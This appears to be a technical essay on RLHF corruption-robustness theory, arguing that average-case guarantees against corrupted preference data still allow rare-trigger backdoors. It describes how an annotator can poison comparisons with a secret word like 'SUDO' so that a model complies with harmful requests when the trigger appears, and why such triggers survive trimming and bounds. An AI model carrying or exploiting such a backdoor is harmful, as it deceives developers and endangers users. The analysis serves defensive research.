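# Why average-case guarantees against corrupted preference data still permit trigger backdoors

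## Preference learning, corrupted data and triggers

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model on people's judgements about which of two outputs is better, and is one of the steps developers use to turn a raw language model into an assistant. The judgements come from many people, some of whom may be careless or hostile. Theorists have therefore designed training algorithms with proofs that the trained model stays close to the best one available even if an attacker corrupts a small fraction of the judgements. In most of these proofs, "close" means close on average over inputs. A backdoor is a planted fault that appears only when an input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. If the trigger is rare, the fault barely changes the average, so whether a proof rules out the backdoor depends on exactly what it bounds.

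### From comparisons to a policy

Preference learning uses comparisons, each consisting of a prompt, two responses to it, and a label recording which response somebody preferred. According to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), companies buy many of these comparisons from data vendors who manage professional annotators, and some products also ask ordinary users to choose between two answers. AI models now supply some of the labels, though Lambert reports that frontier labs still treat human preference data as a "competitive moat". Anyone who wants to tamper with the data can therefore try to do so as an annotator, through a vendor, or as a user.

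Developers first fit a reward model, which reads a prompt and a response and outputs a single number, the score. To connect scores with labels they assume a logistic formula, usually under the name Bradley-Terry. For a prompt $x$ and responses $y_1$ and $y_2$, the probability that a person prefers $y_1$ is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

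Equal scores give a probability of one half, a lead of 1 gives about 73%, and a lead of 3 gives about 95%. Training adjusts the model's scores to make the recorded labels as probable as possible. It does this by minimizing the average, over all comparisons, of the penalty $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_{\text{chosen}}) - r(x,y_{\text{rejected}}))$, which is large when the model scores the rejected response higher.

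The formula uses only differences between scores. As Lambert points out, adding the same constant to every score changes nothing, so the labels show how responses rank against each other and by how much, but not their absolute quality. Under the formula, honest labels are also noisy. If true rewards lie between 0 and 1, the largest possible difference is 1, so honest annotators will pick the worse response at least 27% of the time. A false label therefore can't be identified just because it contradicts the true reward, since many honest labels do too.

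With the reward model in hand, developers train the policy, the model that will actually produce responses. The policy writes a response, the reward model scores it, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring responses more likely. In the usual version, which *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) summarises in its preliminaries, the policy $\pi$ maximises

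$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \rho,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

Here $\rho$ is the distribution of prompts. The KL term measures how far the policy has drifted from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets the price of drifting. No human label appears anywhere in this expression. An attacker who has corrupted comparisons can reach the policy only through the reward model, but whatever errors the reward model has absorbed are now part of the target. (Direct preference optimization, a popular shortcut, fits the policy to the comparisons without a separate reward model. The theorems at issue here mostly keep the two stages apart.)

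Theoretical papers describe the same pipeline in different terms. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, call the prompt a state and the response an action. They assume the true reward is linear, $r(x,y) = \langle \theta, \phi(x,y) \rangle$, where $\phi$ turns a prompt and response into $d$ numbers, called features, and $\theta$ holds the weights to be learned. For a language model, they think of $\phi$ as the network with its last layer removed. Other papers compare whole trajectories, which are sequences of $H$ states and actions. A single prompt and response is the case $H = 1$.

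### What an attacker may change, and what for

The standard description of tampering is epsilon-corruption. *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2026) defines it for a dataset of $N$ comparisons produced by honest people. An attacker inspects the whole dataset, chooses up to $\varepsilon N$ comparisons, and arbitrarily changes both their labels and the features of what the annotators compared. The training algorithm is not told which comparisons the attacker changed. The paper calls this Huber contamination, but statisticians often reserve that name for a weaker model, in which the bad items come at random from some other distribution and nobody looks at the data first.

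The epsilon-corruption model allows the attacker a great deal, so a proof under it deserves respect. Such a proof covers lazy annotators, coordinated label-flipping and attacks nobody has thought of yet. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026) adopts the model for several interacting learners. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Ni and Lai, 2026) uses a similar model, in which the attacker can flip a limited number of labels and change nothing else.

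One way an attacker can use the allowed corruption is to make the model worse overall. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, calls this availability poisoning in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, and notes that developers can usually detect it by monitoring ordinary performance metrics, which fall sharply. Flipping labels for this purpose may also require corrupting a large share of the data.

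In a trigger backdoor attack, the attacker wants the model to behave normally except on inputs that carry the trigger, where it should do what the attacker chose. NIST traces the first backdoor poisoning attack to BadNets (2017), in which researchers stamped a small patch on some training images and relabelled them. The trained classifier then put any image with the patch into the attacker's chosen class. *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (Manoj and Blum, 2021) uses a spam filter as its example. The attacker takes typical spam, adds an invisible pixel or an odd character, and labels it "not spam". The trained filter still catches ordinary spam, so its owner sees nothing wrong, but any message with the mark gets through. In the paper's formal version, the trigger must be innocuous, meaning that adding it does not change the correct answer, so marked spam is still spam.

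For preference data, Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, describe an annotator who writes a harmful request, appends a secret word such as "SUDO", and marks the more harmful of the two responses as the better one. The dataset they worked with makes this easy to picture, because there a single annotator both chose the prompt and ranked the responses. The attacker hopes for a reward model that ranks correctly without the word and backwards with it:

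$$r(x, y_{\text{safe}}) > r(x, y_{\text{harmful}}), \qquad r(x + \text{trigger},\, y_{\text{harmful}}) > r(x + \text{trigger},\, y_{\text{safe}}).$$

A policy trained against such a reward model may learn to refuse harmful requests in general but comply when a request contains the trigger word. Experiments are needed to measure how often this works. The definition of epsilon-corruption does not rule out this attack, and the attacker wants the policy to behave well without the trigger because that keeps the backdoor hidden.

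Let $p$ be the probability that an ordinary prompt, drawn from $\rho$, happens to contain the trigger, and let $q$ be the fraction of prompts that contain it once the model is in use. The attacker knows the trigger and can type it or plant it in text that other people will feed to the model, so $q$ can be far larger than $p$.

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, give a definition of a backdoor that needs no training data at all. Take an original function $f$ and an altered function $f^*$. The alteration is a valid backdoor for the trigger input $x^*$ if

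$$P_{x \sim \rho}\big(f^*(x) \neq f(x)\big) \leq \tau \quad \text{but} \quad f^*(x^*) \neq f(x^*),$$

with $\tau$ some small tolerance. (They write $\varepsilon$ for it; it has nothing to do with the corrupted fraction.) The first condition is a statement about an average. A backdoor in this sense is by definition a change that hardly registers when somebody averages over ordinary inputs, which ought to make one cautious about any promise expressed as such an average.

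### What the guarantees bound

People use the reward model mainly to train a policy, so Zhu and colleagues judge the outcome by the policy. For a prompt $x$, let $\pi^*(x)$ be the response with the highest true reward $r^*$ and $\hat\pi(x)$ the response of the learned policy. The loss at that prompt is

$$\Delta(x) = r^*(x, \pi^*(x)) - r^*(x, \hat\pi(x)),$$

which is never negative, because no response beats the best one. The suboptimality gap is the mean of $\Delta(x)$ over prompts drawn from $\rho$. A gap of zero means that the policy gives a best response on essentially every prompt that ordinary use would produce.

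An average-case guarantee is a proven upper bound $B$ on that mean:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \rho}\big[\Delta(x)\big] \leq B.$$

A policy that loses 0.05 on every prompt satisfies this bound with $B = 0.05$. So does a policy that loses 1 on every twentieth prompt and nothing on the rest, although users would easily tell the two apart.

A pointwise guarantee holds at one given input, however improbable that input is:

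$$\Delta(x) \leq b(x).$$

Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2022) study a version for classifiers in *Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks*. For each input $x$, their learner returns a label and a corruption level, which is a share of the training data. The label is correct as long as the attacker changed no more than that share and the true rule belongs to the class of rules under consideration. This holds even if the attacker knew $x$ in advance and used every change to target it.

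A conditional guarantee sits in between. It bounds the average within a specified set $G$ of inputs, such as medical questions or prompts in Welsh:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \rho}\big[\Delta(x) \mid x \in G\big] \leq B_G.$$

The idea has also been studied for reasons that don't involve an attacker. Tosh and Hsu (2021), in *Simple and near-optimal algorithms for hidden stratification and multi-group learning*, give the example of lung-cancer diagnosis, where aggressive forms of the disease can be rarer than others. A learning algorithm may reach a higher overall accuracy by concentrating its errors on images of these aggressive forms. Tosh and Hsu therefore require that, for every group in a stated collection, the average loss be not much higher than that of the best available predictor for that group.

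The word "adversarial" invites a misreading at this point. A corruption-robustness theorem is worst-case, and it says so, but the worst case is over attacks. Write $A$ for an attack within the budget and $\Delta_A(x)$ for the loss at $x$ of the policy that results from it. The usual theorem establishes, with high probability over the draw of the clean data, that

$$\max_{A}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \rho}\big[\Delta_A(x)\big] \leq B.$$

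A pointwise guarantee under attack would require $\max_A \Delta_A(x) \leq b(x)$ at the input in question, with no expectation over inputs. The usual theorem instead bounds the average of $\Delta_A(x)$ over inputs for the worst-case attacker $A$. This bound holds even against someone planting a backdoor, but they don't need to break it because they aren't trying to make the average large.

The attacker and the defender measure error very differently. Manoj and Blum count the attack as a success if the classifier errs on nearly all *marked* inputs from the class under attack. This is a conditional probability, so it does not depend on how rare the mark is in ordinary traffic. The defender's bound, by contrast, weights each input by how often it appears in ordinary traffic.

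This way of measuring robustness is old. Balcan and colleagues observe that the classic theory of malicious noise, which goes back to Leslie Valiant in 1985, covers only attackers who want to raise the overall error rate, not those who want errors on chosen test points. Some newer work gives more weight to bad cases. Ni and Lai measure performance by conditional value-at-risk, the mean over the worst $\alpha$ share of outcomes. But this is still an average over a share fixed in advance, and a fault can be much rarer than $\alpha$.

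### A running example

In the example used throughout this argument, a developer trains a policy on 100,000 comparisons, using an algorithm with a proven guarantee against epsilon-corruption at $\varepsilon = 1\%$. An attacker can therefore inspect the data and rewrite 1,000 comparisons however they like, so the poisoning budget is $k = 1{,}000$. True reward runs from 0 for the worst possible response to 1 for the best, and the theorem guarantees a suboptimality gap of at most $B = 0.05$. The attacker picks a trigger that appears in a fraction $p = 10^{-6}$ of ordinary prompts.

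The numbers are invented, but the size of the dataset is plausible, since Rando and Tramèr ran their experiments on roughly 42,500 comparisons. The value of $B$ is the most generous of them. Published bounds usually include unspecified constants and factors for the number of features and the length of a trajectory, so a developer would be unlikely to get a figure as clean as 0.05.

The developer has to decide whether this proof justifies deploying the policy to people who might type the trigger, or paste in a document where someone else has typed it. That depends on whether a policy can meet the bound of 0.05 and still show the planted behaviour, and on whether the theorem's assumptions already rule out the trigger. If the bound allows the behaviour and the assumptions don't rule out the trigger, the developer must choose which stronger guarantee to ask for, and decide whether it is worth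 the extra data, extra computation or lost accuracy.

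## What a corruption-robustness theorem promises

What the developer's figure of 0.05 covers depends on the theorem behind it. Mandal and colleagues proved the first corruption-robustness theorems for learning a policy from a fixed set of corrupted comparisons, and later papers use their results as a baseline. Their method fits a reward model to the comparisons that look most credible. It then finds the other reward models consistent with the data and trains a policy that does well even under the least favourable of them.

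### Fitting the reward model

Ordinary training fits the weights $\theta$ to all the recorded labels. Trimmed maximum likelihood lets the algorithm ignore a share $\varepsilon$ of the comparisons, and the algorithm chooses which ones:

$$\hat\theta = \arg\max_{\theta}\; \max_{S:\,|S| = (1-\varepsilon)N}\; \sum_{n \in S} \log P_\theta(o_n \mid x_n).$$

Here $o_n$ is the label of comparison $n$, and $x_n$ is the difference between the features of its two responses. Trying every subset $S$ would take far too long, so the algorithm alternates between keeping the $1-\varepsilon$ share of comparisons that are most probable under the current weights and refitting the weights to those comparisons. It stops when a round raises the log-likelihood by less than $\varepsilon^2$. This may miss the best combination of weights and subset, but the proof requires only a point where no small change to the weights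 would raise the log-likelihood by much.

In the running example, the algorithm drops 1,000 comparisons, but the proof doesn't assume that these are the 1,000 the attacker rewrote. Honest annotators pick the worse response at least 27% of the time, so the data also contain more than 26,000 honest labels that look wrong. Each comparison influences the weights in proportion to the probability that the model gives to the opposite label, so trimming removes the most influential comparisons, whose labels the model rates as very improbable. The false comparisons that remain make up a share of at most about $\varepsilon$, and together they can't move the weights far if the clean comparisons constrain the weights well enough. Comparisons that carry a trigger can also survive trimming, because a model with a feature for the trigger can learn to assign high probability to the poisoned labels unless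 enough clean comparisons involve the same feature.

An attacker who can rewrite features as well as labels can also make one comparison outweigh thousands of others by giving it extreme features. The algorithm therefore begins by estimating the spread of the features with a method that tolerates corruption. It then rescales the features so that every direction has a similar spread, and filters out the outliers.

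### Choosing a policy under pessimism

If the clean comparisons vary in every direction of the feature space, a condition called uniform coverage, $\hat\theta$ lands close to the true weights. The algorithm can then simply hand the fitted reward model to an existing corruption-robust reinforcement learning method. Under weaker conditions the data may say little about some directions, and a single estimate could be badly wrong there. Mandal and colleagues then build a confidence set $\Theta$. It contains all weights whose average log-likelihood falls short of that of $\hat\theta$ by no more than

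$$\zeta = 6\varepsilon H\sqrt{d} + \frac{2d}{N}\log\frac{HN}{\delta},$$

where $\delta$ is the probability that the guarantee fails. More data shrink the right-hand term but not the left-hand one, which allows for corruption.

Let $A_\theta(\pi)$ be the average reward of policy $\pi$ under weights $\theta$, minus the average reward of a fixed reference policy. (The subtraction is there because labels reveal only differences in reward.) The algorithm aims for the policy with the best worst case:

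$$\hat\pi = \arg\max_\pi\, m(\pi), \qquad m(\pi) = \min_{\theta \in \Theta} A_\theta(\pi).$$

Suppose one policy has an estimated advantage of 0.9, but the data are consistent with anything from 0.3 to 1, while another has an estimated advantage of 0.7 and a range of 0.6 to 0.8. A pessimistic method chooses the second policy, because its worst case is 0.6 rather than 0.3. An attacker therefore can't succeed simply by inflating the reward of responses that the data barely cover.

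The proof that pessimism works takes one line. If $\Theta$ contains the true weights $\theta^*$, then for any comparison policy $\pi^\dagger$

$$A_{\theta^*}(\pi^\dagger) - A_{\theta^*}(\hat\pi) \;\leq\; A_{\theta^*}(\pi^\dagger) - m(\hat\pi) \;\leq\; A_{\theta^*}(\pi^\dagger) - m(\pi^\dagger).$$

The left inequality holds because a policy's worst-case value never exceeds its true value, and the right one holds because $\hat\pi$ has the highest worst-case value of all policies. The right-hand side involves only $\pi^\dagger$, so the data need to determine the reward of only that one good policy, not of every policy the algorithm might have chosen.

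The algorithm gets this guarantee by being cautious, and in the running example it is so cautious that it may as well return the reference policy. A reward model that scores all responses equally has an average log-loss of about 0.69 per comparison. The true reward model can't do better than about 0.58, because even uncorrupted labels are so noisy. With $\varepsilon = 1\%$ and only four features, $\zeta$ is 0.12, which is more than the difference between the two losses. The confidence set therefore includes the model that scores all responses equally, even if nobody has tampered with the data, so no policy has a worst case above zero.

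### How the bounds grow with epsilon

Mandal and colleagues prove three bounds on the suboptimality gap, each under a different coverage condition. The table omits unspecified constants and all coverage constants except $\xi$. Its last two columns evaluate only the part of each bound that depends on $\varepsilon$, with $\delta = 0.05$. For the relative condition number, that part is the term that shrinks more slowly.

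| Coverage condition | What clean data must cover | Bound | $\varepsilon = 1\%$ | $\varepsilon = 0.01\%$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform coverage | every direction of the feature space | $\frac{H^3+\sqrt{Hd}}{\xi}\,e^{2L}\cdot\varepsilon\, e^{\sqrt{\log(1/2\delta\varepsilon)}}$ | 0.14 | 0.003 |
| Relative condition number | directions in which the target policy differs from a reference | $H^2 d\,\varepsilon^{1/2} + H^{5/4}d^{3/4}\,\varepsilon^{1/4}$ | 0.32 | 0.10 |
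| Generalized coverage ratio | the average features of the target policy | $H^2 d^{3/2}\,\varepsilon^{1/2}$ | 0.10 | 0.01 |

The paper describes the uniform-coverage bound as $\varepsilon^{1-o(1)}$, meaning that the exponent approaches 1 as $\varepsilon$ goes to zero. This describes the bound only for very small $\varepsilon$, and at $\varepsilon = 1\%$ the nearly linear factor is larger than $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$.

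The fourth root comes from how the algorithm finds the least favourable weights. It needs the slope of the best policy's value with respect to the weights, but the reinforcement learning method it calls returns only values. The algorithm therefore estimates the slope by making small random changes to the weights and measuring how the value changes. An error of size $f$ in those values can become an error of about $\sqrt{f}$ in the result, and $f$ is already of order $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. For the generalized coverage ratio, the paper introduces a method that also returns the slope, which brings the bound back to $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$.

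Zhou, Wu and Orabona (2025), in *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment*, found that an earlier version of the proof omitted the factor $e^{2L}$, where $L$ limits the length of the feature vectors. The proof had used the logistic curve's steepest slope where it needed the shallowest. The curve flattens when two rewards are far apart, so such comparisons provide less information about the exact weights. The July 2026 version corrects this in the theorem, but its summary table still omits the factor.

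Zhou and colleagues also prove a simpler bound under uniform coverage, for attackers who can change only labels. Its corruption term is a constant times $\varepsilon/(\gamma\xi)$, where $\gamma$ is the shallowest slope of the logistic curve, and their proof gives a constant of 4. In the running example, $1/\gamma$ is about 5. Zhou and colleagues note that $\xi$ can't exceed $1/d$ when the features have length at most 1, so the corruption term in this example is at least 0.2 times the number of features. With five features, it exceeds the whole range of the reward. With 1,000 features, keeping the bound to 0.05 would require that less than one comparison in 100,000 be corrupted. The trained policy may be far better than its bound. The formula is useful for showing how the damage scales, but we shouldn't expect it to produce a useful number for a language model.

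### Five questions to ask of the theorem

The abstract of a paper in this field typically gives a rate in $\varepsilon$ and a coverage condition. Five questions recover the rest.

1. What quantity does the theorem bound? For Mandal and colleagues it is lost true reward. Other papers bound the error in the weights, the distance between two policies, or regret, which adds up the losses over a period of learning.

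2. Over which distribution does it average? An expectation over prompts is easy to spot, but papers on reinforcement learning often write the value from a fixed start state $s_0$. For a chatbot, $s_0$ is the moment before the prompt arrives, so that value is also an average over prompts. Ye, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation*, who learn from numerical rewards instead of comparisons, bound the gap at any given initial state. If the initial state is the prompt, their guarantee is pointwise in form. The bound divides by a coverage coefficient, however, and that coefficient decides whether it says anything useful.

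3. With which policy does it compare the learned one? Being close to the best policy is a much stronger promise than being close to the best policy that the data happen to cover.

4. Over which attacks does it take the worst case? Mandal and colleagues allow full epsilon-corruption, but many papers allow less under the same word, "corruption".

5. What does it assume? Here the list is long: rewards and transitions linear in known features, logistic labels, a correct value of $\varepsilon$ supplied to the algorithm, coverage, and enough data. Under the relative condition number, "enough" means at least on the order of $d^5/\varepsilon^3$ comparisons. At $\varepsilon = 1\%$ that is a million for a single feature, so the running example's dataset would not qualify.

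### The same questions for later results

Like Mandal and colleagues, Zhou and colleagues average the lost reward over prompts. (They write $\alpha$ for the corrupted share, which is $\varepsilon$ here, and use $\varepsilon$ for privacy.) Their bound for RLHF holds against any comparison policy that the data cover, and it grows as $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ rather than Mandal and colleagues' $\varepsilon^{1/4}$. Their bound for direct preference optimization (DPO) grows at the same rate but requires the data to cover every policy in the class, because DPO has no pessimistic step. They also study annotators who protect their privacy by randomly flipping some of their own labels. If 27% of labels flip and the attacker corrupts the data afterwards, the corruption term roughly doubles.

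The improved rate assumes a weaker attacker, who can change labels but not prompts or responses. In the backdoor attack that Rando and Tramèr describe, the annotator writes the secret word into the prompt. The theorem doesn't cover that attack because it assumes prompts are drawn honestly from $\rho$.

Weng, He and Zhou (2025), in *Improved Bounds for Private and Robust Alignment*, weaken the attacker further by assuming that each label independently has probability $\varepsilon$ of coming from a bad source, so nobody chooses which comparisons to corrupt. They reanalyse an algorithm from *SquareχPO* (2025), whose original bound grew as $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, and show that the gap grows only linearly, which looks like the best rate available. Their result requires coverage of the best policy, but not linear rewards or uniform coverage. Suppose that 1,000 of the 100,000 comparisons contain the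 trigger. Under epsilon-corruption at 1%, the attacker can flip all 1,000, whereas about ten would be corrupt under Weng and colleagues' definition.

The multi-agent extension, *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback*, keeps the strong attacker but bounds the Nash gap, which is the sum over agents of how much each could gain by switching policy while the others keep theirs. A group can have a Nash gap of zero and still do badly, as in the prisoner's dilemma. The bound is nearly linear in $\varepsilon$ under uniform coverage and grows as $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ when the data cover only one equilibrium and the ways a single agent can depart from it. The procedures behind both results are computationally intractable. A third procedure runs in quasi-polynomial time, but its guarantee is for a looser kind of equilibrium in which the agents may coordinate.

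*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) instead gives a guarantee that holds at any fixed prompt. Flipping a label shifts that comparison's contribution to the DPO gradient by an amount that depends only on the features. The defender can therefore compute before training which $K$ comparisons would do the most damage if flipped, and drop them without looking at the labels. The theorem limits how far the trained policy can differ from the one that ordinary DPO would have learned from clean data, which may have faults of its own.

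This answers the objection about averages, but the bound is very loose. With 1% of labels flipped, ten features, and the common setting $\beta = 0.1$, the closed-form bound on the KL divergence between the clean and attacked policies at a given prompt is about 18, even with ideal data. A bound that large allows the attacked policy to always give a response to which the clean policy assigns a probability of one in 65 million.

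Ni and Lai average over the worst $\alpha$ share of outcomes, which gives more weight to rare failures. The corruption penalty in their bound is proportional to $1/\alpha$, so focusing on the worst millionth of outcomes multiplies the penalty by a million. The penalty grows because extra weight on the worst outcomes also gives extra weight to any errors the attacker has placed there.

| Result | Quantity bounded, and growth with corruption | Averaged over | Compared with | Attacker may | Main assumptions |
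|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandal and colleagues | lost reward; near $\varepsilon$, $\varepsilon^{1/2}$ or $\varepsilon^{1/4}$ | prompts and responses | best policy, or a target the data cover | rewrite labels and features of chosen comparisons | linear rewards and transitions; coverage |
| Zhou and colleagues | lost reward; $\varepsilon$ or $\varepsilon^{1/2}$ | prompts and responses | best policy, or for RLHF any the data cover | change labels of chosen comparisons | linear rewards or log-linear policies; coverage |
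| Weng and colleagues | lost reward; $\varepsilon$ | prompts and responses | best policy | corrupt each label with probability $\varepsilon$, without choosing which | logistic labels; coverage of the best policy |
| *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* | Nash gap; near $\varepsilon$ or $\varepsilon^{1/2}$ | play from a fixed start state | each agent's best alternative | rewrite labels and features of chosen comparisons | linear game; coverage |
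| Yang and colleagues | KL divergence; $(K/N)^2$ | responses at any one prompt | ordinary DPO on clean data | flip up to $K$ chosen labels | log-linear policies; training stays in a bounded region |
| Ni and Lai | regret; linear in the number of flips | worst $\alpha$ share of trajectories | best policy by the same measure | flip a limited number of labels, after seeing them | linear rewards |

### What holds against indiscriminate corruption

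Most of these theorems limit the average loss, which an attacker must raise to make the model worse overall. If the corrupted share of the data halves, the bound shrinks by a known factor. More data won't eliminate the corruption term, and Zhou and colleagues cite a lower bound for a closely related problem which indicates that no algorithm could eliminate it.

Much of this robustness comes from good coverage, as Zhou and colleagues' argument under uniform coverage shows. Flipping one label out of $N$ moves the average gradient by at most $1/N$, so $\varepsilon N$ flips move it by at most $\varepsilon$. The clean data give the loss a curvature of at least about $\gamma\xi$, so the weights shift by roughly $\varepsilon/(\gamma\xi)$. Without privacy noise, the algorithm in this theorem is plain maximum likelihood with no trimming, so a developer who advertises a linear guarantee against label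 flips may be describing ordinary training.

Special algorithms are worth using when the learner gathers its own data and coverage can be poor. *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (2026) gives a lower bound for a standard method that treats all observations alike. Over $K$ rounds with total corruption $\omega$, its regret on some problems reaches the order of $\omega\sqrt{K}$, or $K$ if that is smaller. With 1,000 units of corruption in 100,000 rounds, this is a substantial loss in every round. Ni and Lai give less weight to comparisons in poorly explored directions, where one false label can do the most damage. For the ordinary average ($\alpha = 1$), their corruption penalty is proportional to the number of flips, with no factor of $\sqrt{K}$. Spread over 100,000 rounds, 1,000 flips would add a penalty of roughly 0.05 per feature per round,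 up to constants and logarithms.

Experiments on language models are more limited than the theory. Mandal and colleagues simulated a grid world and left language models to future work. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on 1,697 synthetic comparisons about personal finance, using a version of DPO that corrects for random label flips. With a tenth of the labels corrupted in addition to the random flips added for privacy, an AI judge preferred the resulting model to the one it started from in 59% to 70% of cases. The corrupted labels were picked at random, as they might be with careless annotators, whereas someone planting a trigger would choose which labels to corrupt.

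## How much harm a rare trigger can hide inside the bound

The ideal policy from an attacker's point of view gives a best response to every prompt without the trigger and the worst possible response to every prompt with it. Suppose true reward runs from 0 to $R$, and let $T$ be the set of prompts that contain the trigger, so that $p$ is the probability that a prompt drawn from $\rho$ falls in $T$. The loss $\Delta(x)$ is zero outside $T$ and at most $R$ inside it. The suboptimality gap is therefore

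$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \rho}\big[\Delta(x)\big] = p\;\mathbb{E}\big[\Delta(x) \mid x \in T\big] \leq pR,$$

and the policy satisfies every average-case guarantee with $B \geq pR$. In the running example, $R = 1$ and $p = 10^{-6}$. The backdoor costs at most 0.000001, while the theorem allows 0.05. That allowance has room for 50,000 such backdoors, each with its own trigger.

The proof doesn't depend on comparisons, training or $\varepsilon$, so a better algorithm helps only if it makes $B$ smaller than $pR$. Suppose the bound shrinks in proportion to $\varepsilon$ and equals $5\varepsilon$ here. If the attacker could change only one of the 100,000 comparisons, the bound would be 0.00005, which is still fifty times the average loss the backdoor causes. No algorithm can reduce $B$ to zero while $\varepsilon$ stays fixed.

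The same argument works for classifiers. *Rethinking Molecular Graph Backdoors under Chemistry-aware Admission* (2026), which studies models that label molecules, takes a clean classifier and replaces its answer with the attacker's label whenever a molecule contains a certain substructure. The error rate on ordinary molecules rises by at most the probability that a molecule contains the substructure and the attacker's label for it is wrong. The paper adds that even when the error rate stays low, a rare substructure may still look odd to someone inspecting the data.

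$T$ can be any rare set of inputs and needn't involve a secret word. In *Attack of the Tails*, Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020) planted edge-case backdoors in models that many devices train jointly. The backdoors targeted inputs that look easy but rarely appear in training or test data. An attacker doesn't have to add anything to these inputs.

### What the bound implies about triggered prompts

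We can also run the argument backwards. If the gap is at most $B$, and no prompt has a negative loss, then the triggered prompts alone contribute at most $B$ to the average. Dividing by their probability gives

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\Delta(x) \mid x \in T\big] \leq \frac{B}{p}.$$

No policy can lose more than $R$ on a prompt, so this limit adds no constraint when $p \leq B/R$. The developer's guarantee therefore doesn't further limit the loss on prompts containing a trigger that appears in 5% of prompts or fewer.

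| Share of ordinary prompts with the trigger | Most the backdoor can add to the gap | Limit that $B = 0.05$ puts on the average triggered loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001% (running example) | 0.000001 | 50,000 (no limit) |
| 0.1% | 0.001 | 50 (no limit) |
| 5% | 0.05 | 1 (no limit) |
| 10% | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.1 |

A developer who knows how much of the gap comes from ordinary prompts can lower the threshold a little. If ordinary prompts account for 0.04 of the gap, only 0.01 remains for triggered ones, and the threshold falls from 5% of prompts to 1%. Lowering it to one prompt in a million would require knowing the loss on ordinary prompts to about six decimal places, far more precision than test samples of a practical size can provide.

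The step from $B$ to $B/p$ needs a comparison policy that is optimal at every prompt. Otherwise the learned policy can beat it on some prompts, and those gains offset losses elsewhere. Suppose the trigger appears in 10% of prompts and the learned policy beats the comparison policy by 0.06 on the other 90%. These gains lower the average loss by 0.054, so the triggered prompts can add 0.104 to it without breaking a bound of 0.05. That is an average loss of 1.04 per triggered prompt, which exceeds the range of the reward, whereas the limit was 0.5 with a comparison policy that is optimal everywhere.

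Mandal and colleagues' theorem for uniform coverage compares the learned policy with the best policy overall, so $B/p$ applies there. Their theorems for weaker coverage compare it with a target policy, which may be mediocre on many prompts. The first half of the argument holds in both cases, because a policy that falls at most $pR$ short of the best one also falls at most $pR$ short of any other.

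### Tasks with many steps

An AI agent that browses the web or edits files makes many decisions during a task and may encounter the trigger at any of them. Let the task have $H$ steps, each with a reward between 0 and $R$, and let $p$ now be the probability that the trigger appears at some point during a task. A backdoored policy can act optimally until the trigger appears and badly afterward. It loses at most $HR$ on tasks where the trigger appears and nothing on the others, so its gap is at most $pHR$. If a task has 20 steps and the trigger appears in one task in a million, the gap is at most $0.00002R$.

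The reverse direction uses the performance difference lemma, a standard result that *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026) gives in a convenient form. Let $V_h^*(x)$ be the reward that optimal play would collect from state $x$ at step $h$ onwards, and $Q_h^*(x,a)$ the reward from taking action $a$ there and playing optimally afterwards. The cost of the learned policy's decision in that state is

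$$\ell_h(x) = V_h^*(x) - \sum_a \hat\pi_h(a \mid x)\, Q_h^*(x,a),$$

which is never negative. According to the lemma, the gap equals the sum of these costs over all steps, with each state weighted by how often the *learned* policy visits it. If the learned policy visits $n_T$ triggered states per task on average, the average cost of its decisions there is at most $B/n_T$. A single decision can't cost more than $HR$, so the limit is empty once $n_T \leq B/(HR)$.

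Longer tasks let an attacker use a more frequent trigger without exceeding the bound, because the harm from a backdoor grows in proportion to $H$, whereas each of Mandal and colleagues' bounds contains a term that grows as $H^2$ or $H^3$. If $B$ grows as $H^2$, doubling the task length doubles the trigger frequency below which the guarantee gives no protection.

### Whether training would produce such a policy

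So far this shows only that the guarantee permits a backdoor. Whether training produces one depends on the data, the features and the algorithm.

If a trigger occurs in one in a million prompts, 100,000 honest comparisons will contain it 0.1 times on average. An attacker can put it into 1,000 comparisons, which makes it about 10,000 times as common in the training data as in the prompts over which the guarantee averages. Nearly all the evidence on how to treat the trigger then comes from the attacker.

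A learner that fits this mixture well will tend to produce the attacker's chosen output when the trigger is present. *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* (Wang, Kundu and colleagues, 2023) studies classifiers trained on data in which a share $\varepsilon$ of the items carry the trigger and the attacker's label. It bounds the error on triggered inputs, measured against the attacker's label, by roughly $r/\varepsilon$ plus some smaller terms, where $r$ is the average error on the poisoned mixture. This is the same argument as $B/p$, but here it favours the attacker. If $\varepsilon$ is 1% and the average error is 0.1%, the model departs from the attacker's label on at most about 10% of triggered inputs. The paper also finds that the best trigger moves an input in the direction in which clean data thin out fastest, and that when clean data don't vary at all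 in some direction, an arbitrarily small trigger can be enough.

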